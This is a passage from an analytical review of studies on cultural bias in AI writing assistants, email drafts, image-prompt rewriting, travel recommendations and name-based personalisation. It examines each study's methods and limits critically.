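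A simple classifier then predicted from the embeddings whether an Indian or an American had written each text. It was 90.6% accurate on texts written without suggestions and 83.5% accurate on those written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Labeling every email written with suggestions as Indian would have been 55% accurate, so the classifier could barely distinguish the two groups in those emails.

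Two groups that accept phrases from the same model will become more alike even if neither imitates the other. To see which group moved towards the other, the researchers compared each group's texts written with suggestions against the other group's texts written without them. The suggestions brought Indian texts closer to ordinary American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to ordinary Indian writing by 0.12. This fits a shift towards American style, but the researchers did not test whether the two figures differ by more than chance. They also treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

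The style of the Indian texts changed in at least one way. The Indians used a less varied vocabulary than the Americans when writing without suggestions, but this difference disappeared when they had them. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the overall convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

The evidence that suggestions changed what people wrote about is weaker. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without. Indian public figures appeared in 16 of 36 essays with suggestions and 13 of 24 without. Differences this small could easily be chance. The researchers also report that essays with suggestions left out regional kinds of biryani and details of Diwali, such as firecrackers. But their printed examples of these essays mention Hyderabadi biryani and fireworks. The examples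 more clearly show that suggestions added stock phrases, such as "rich flavors" and "joyous celebrations".

Indian participants finished 35% faster with suggestions and American participants 30% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the suggestions helped the Americans more, but they base this on each person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. That measure tends to be lower for anyone who accepts more suggestions, as the Indians did.

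### Follow-up experiments

Two follow-ups support parts of these findings, though neither repeats the comparison of Indian and American texts with and without AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 149 people in India and the United States similar tasks, again with suggestions from GPT-4o. On average, accepted suggestions made up 44% of an Indian participant's text and 18% of an American's, which confirms that the Indians relied on them more. But everyone received suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike.

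A warning may help, but the one the researchers tested did not do so reliably. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of the AI's "values", which showed how GPT-4o had answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Reliance fell by 20% on average, but the fall was clear only among people who saw the chart without first answering the questions themselves. In that group, the AI's share of the text was 24%, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. Their texts were also less alike (0.46 against 0.53). In the other two groups that saw a chart, the texts were more alike than in the group without one, at 0.58 and 0.60.

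*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested whole drafts instead of short suggestions. The researchers asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they received one direct draft and one indirect, apologetic draft, in varying order. The researchers counted markers of an indirect or deferential style, such as apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words.

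Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these markers than the American ones. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.7, while the deferential draft raised it by only 0.2. For the Americans, the deferential draft raised the count by 4.9, while the direct draft lowered it by only 0.5. Both groups changed their style much more when the draft's style differed from their own.

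On average, words from the draft made up 87% to 95% of the final email, so the experiment mainly shows how little people edit. If people send a draft almost unchanged, their style will change most when the draft is furthest from what they would have written. A larger change therefore doesn't mean that people find an unfamiliar style more persuasive.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Sakai and colleagues picked drafts that differed as much as possible and analysed only people who had asked for both, which excluded 36% of the Americans and 3% of the Japanese. Models also wrote more deferential drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee would often start from a draft in a more familiar style.

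Still, Americans in the experiment drifted towards a Japanese style as readily as Japanese participants drifted towards an American one, so the outcome depends on which style the product offers.

### The hidden rewriting of image prompts

People who use a writing assistant can read a suggestion before they accept it. Some image generators, however, use a language model to expand the user's request into a longer description before drawing the picture. Users usually can't turn this step off, and the ordinary web versions don't show them the longer description.

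Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined this step in OpenAI's DALL-E-3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen-4. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room". They then made 31 more versions of each, in 15 languages, by naming a place and translating the prompt into a language used there. For example, one version was "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. This gave 8,960 prompts in total.

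The rewritten versions often include famous sights that the user didn't ask for. DALL-E-3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree. It also added the pyramids to a request for a person doing sports in Egypt.

The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten text:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the rewritten prompts with and without the place

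The United States had the lowest scores, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. The rewriting models' cultural default is therefore closest to the United States. Language may explain part of the difference, because the prompts that named no place were in English, as were those for the United States and the United Kingdom.

A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Italy should differ from one in Finland. The second measure tests whether the additions for a place come from a narrow vocabulary that turns up regardless of the subject:

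flattening = ½ × (share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place + share of prompts with at least one of its ten most distinctive words)

Between 77% and 96% of the rewritten prompts for Swiss and Nordic settings contained at least one of those ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", even when the subject was advertising or politics. The distinctive words for other places were often clichés too, such as "pyramid" for Egypt and "sombrero" for Mexico. Switzerland and Finland had the highest flattening scores, and the United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest. The study's summary emphasizes the flattening of non-Western cultures, but the study's strongest examples are rich European countries with plenty of text about them, so a lack of training text is unlikely to be the main cause.

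### Locating the cause

A stereotyped picture could come from the prompt rewriting or from the image model itself. To separate the two, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, and kept all other settings the same. If a stereotype appears with the original prompt, the image model can produce it without rewriting, but if it appears only with the rewritten prompt, the rewriting has caused it.

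This test used English prompts about Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another model described each picture, and the researchers counted how often particular words appeared in the descriptions. The table shows some of the largest changes for Flux. A kurta is a long, loose shirt.

| Country | Word in the description | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
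| United Kingdom | "union", as in Union Jack | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| Australia | "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

These comparisons are good evidence that rewriting prompts can add stereotypes, including stereotypes of the United States. India was a partial exception because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

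The study's overall scores are harder to interpret. Rewriting the prompts made the pictures differ more from those generated without naming a country, but almost any added detail would have this effect. With Flux, the increase was largest for the United States, so the score may not measure stereotyping of other cultures. Some of the flattening scores for images are above 1, which the formula doesn't allow, perhaps because the researchers added the two shares without halving the sum.

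Rewriting also explains only part of the commercial systems' results. On average, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of their pictures were also among the most distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The other distinctive words may come from the image models. The controlled test used only GPT-Image's rewriting. Outside the four English-speaking settings, the researchers repeated it only for Switzerland, where rewriting added words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen".

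*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) uses a similar design to study the values expressed in generated images. It compares two open models, HiDream and FLUX, with and without a tool that rewrites prompts. The researchers tested only English and Chinese because the models followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably, so the comparison leaves out languages in which the models may do worst.

### Places that products leave out

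Image generators refuse some requests. DALL-E-3 refused 72% of the prompts about politics in China, 66% for Taiwan and about half for Russia and Ukraine, but less than 17% for English-speaking countries. Imagen-4 refused none. These refusals probably reflect the developer's safety rules more than what the model has learned, but users still can't get those pictures.

Travel advice can leave places out less visibly. Qadri and colleagues collected 280 answers to prompts of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?", using seven interests. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of the answers, and Western European and East Asian cities in 41% each. No city in West, Central or East Africa, Central Asia or the Caribbean appeared in any answer. South Asian cities came up mainly when the stated interest was spirituality.

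Some of this imbalance would exist in any list of popular destinations, and the researchers did not compare the answers with travel agents' advice or tourist numbers. The narrow range of cities within regions is harder to defend. London was the only city named in Northern Europe, and Paris made up 94% of the mentions of Western Europe.

### What people consider important in their own culture

A model can also describe a country accurately and still emphasise things that matter little to the people who live there. In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) tested for this using survey answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. People had described in their own words the objects, practices or other features of their culture they considered most important. A language model sorted the answers into 11 categories plus "other".

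On average, buildings and places made up 45% of the labels, customs 14%, and food and values 7% each. These shares varied considerably by country. Food made up 14% in France but 1% in India, where religious rituals made up 10%. In South Korea, communication made up 14%.

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 prompts about each country's culture, five times each, and recorded which categories every answer mentioned. The models tended to cover all the categories fairly evenly. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. The study covered only nine countries, so one or two of them could account for the difference.

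The three models' errors were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97. Van Liemt and colleagues attribute this to a shared bias in the training text, which they compare to a tourist's view of a country. A simpler explanation is that all three models may give every category about the same weight, in which case subtracting the same human answers from each would leave nearly the same errors.

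The comparison also puts models at a disadvantage. One Brazilian answered the survey with a single word, "accents", while a model asked to describe Brazil usually writes several paragraphs that touch on most of the categories. The researchers deliberately gave the models realistic prompts, but a fairer test would ask people and models the same question and limit the length of their answers.

The categories hide some of what people meant. An Indian participant's mention of the Ram temple in Ayodhya counted as architecture, although the temple's importance is obviously religious too. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that models neglect people's deeper social priorities and values. People gave values slightly less than the share of about 9% they would get if all 11 categories had equal weight.

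### What a model presumes from a name

A chatbot often has information about its user, and a first name is among the most common kinds. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 900 names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and treated each country as a culture. It gave four open models the user's name and asked for suggestions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and it agreed with human annotators 95% of the time on a sample of 300.

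Even without a name, the answers favoured some cultures, most often Japan and India. The researchers therefore subtracted this default:

effect of the name = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share without a name

For Korean and Russian names, the effect in Llama was about 0.4 to 0.5, so a Korean name made Korean suggestions much more common. Indian and Japanese names also had strong effects in several models. For Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, the effect was sometimes slightly negative. A smaller test of the closed model GPT-4o-mini gave similar results.

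Many names are used in several countries, and the models tended to favour one or two of them. With the name Juan, 13.9% of the answers favoured Mexico, 11.3% the United States, 6.2% Spain and 3.0% Peru. With Mark, 10.1% favoured the United States and 1.0% Canada. Population explains some of this, since there are more Marks in the United States than in Canada, but a Canadian called Mark is still more likely to get an answer that favours the United States than one that favours Canada.

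Most names had little effect on the models' suggestions, but a few had a large one. Pawar and colleagues call all of these effects bias, although some users might welcome the suggestions. A woman with a Korean name may well want Korean dishes if she lives in Seoul, but may not if she grew up in Brazil. The study didn't ask anyone what they thought of the suggestions, so it measures how often models associate a name with a culture, but not how often that association is wrong or unwelcome.

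### Neutral defaults or adaptation

The case for a neutral default is that it avoids wrong guesses about a user's background. Users get the same answer whatever their name, and they don't have to reveal anything personal.

The objection is that defaults are rarely neutral. GPT-4o suggested Christmas and pizza to the Indian writers when it had no information about their country. Any draft of an email to a supervisor has some level of directness, which will suit some workplaces better than others. Deliberate variety avoids favouring one group, but it can also look odd. For the prompt "a family", DALL-E-3 once described an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children, a combination found in few families anywhere.

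Adapting to the user can avoid some of these problems. In the email experiment, drafts that matched the writer's culture changed the writer's style very little. But adaptation can turn into stereotyping, as when an image system adds a koala because the prompt mentions Australia. A country is also too broad a guide to an individual. If an assistant offered every Indian user the same "Indian" phrases, their writing could become more alike even as it became less American.

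The evidence favours adapting to what users say or show about themselves rather than to what a model infers from a name or country. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a writing assistant could ask for samples of the user's own writing. A recipe assistant could ask what someone normally eats, as the better models did in the breakfast experiment. An image generator could show the rewritten prompt and let the user delete details such as the koala. When a model presumes something, Pawar and colleagues recommend telling the user, who can then correct it.

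None of these experiments tested an assistant that had learned from a user's own writing. One result suggests that users may edit such an assistant's drafts even less, which could be a drawback. The Japanese participants kept slightly more of the draft that matched their culture. Its words made up 90% of the final email, compared with 87% for the direct draft.
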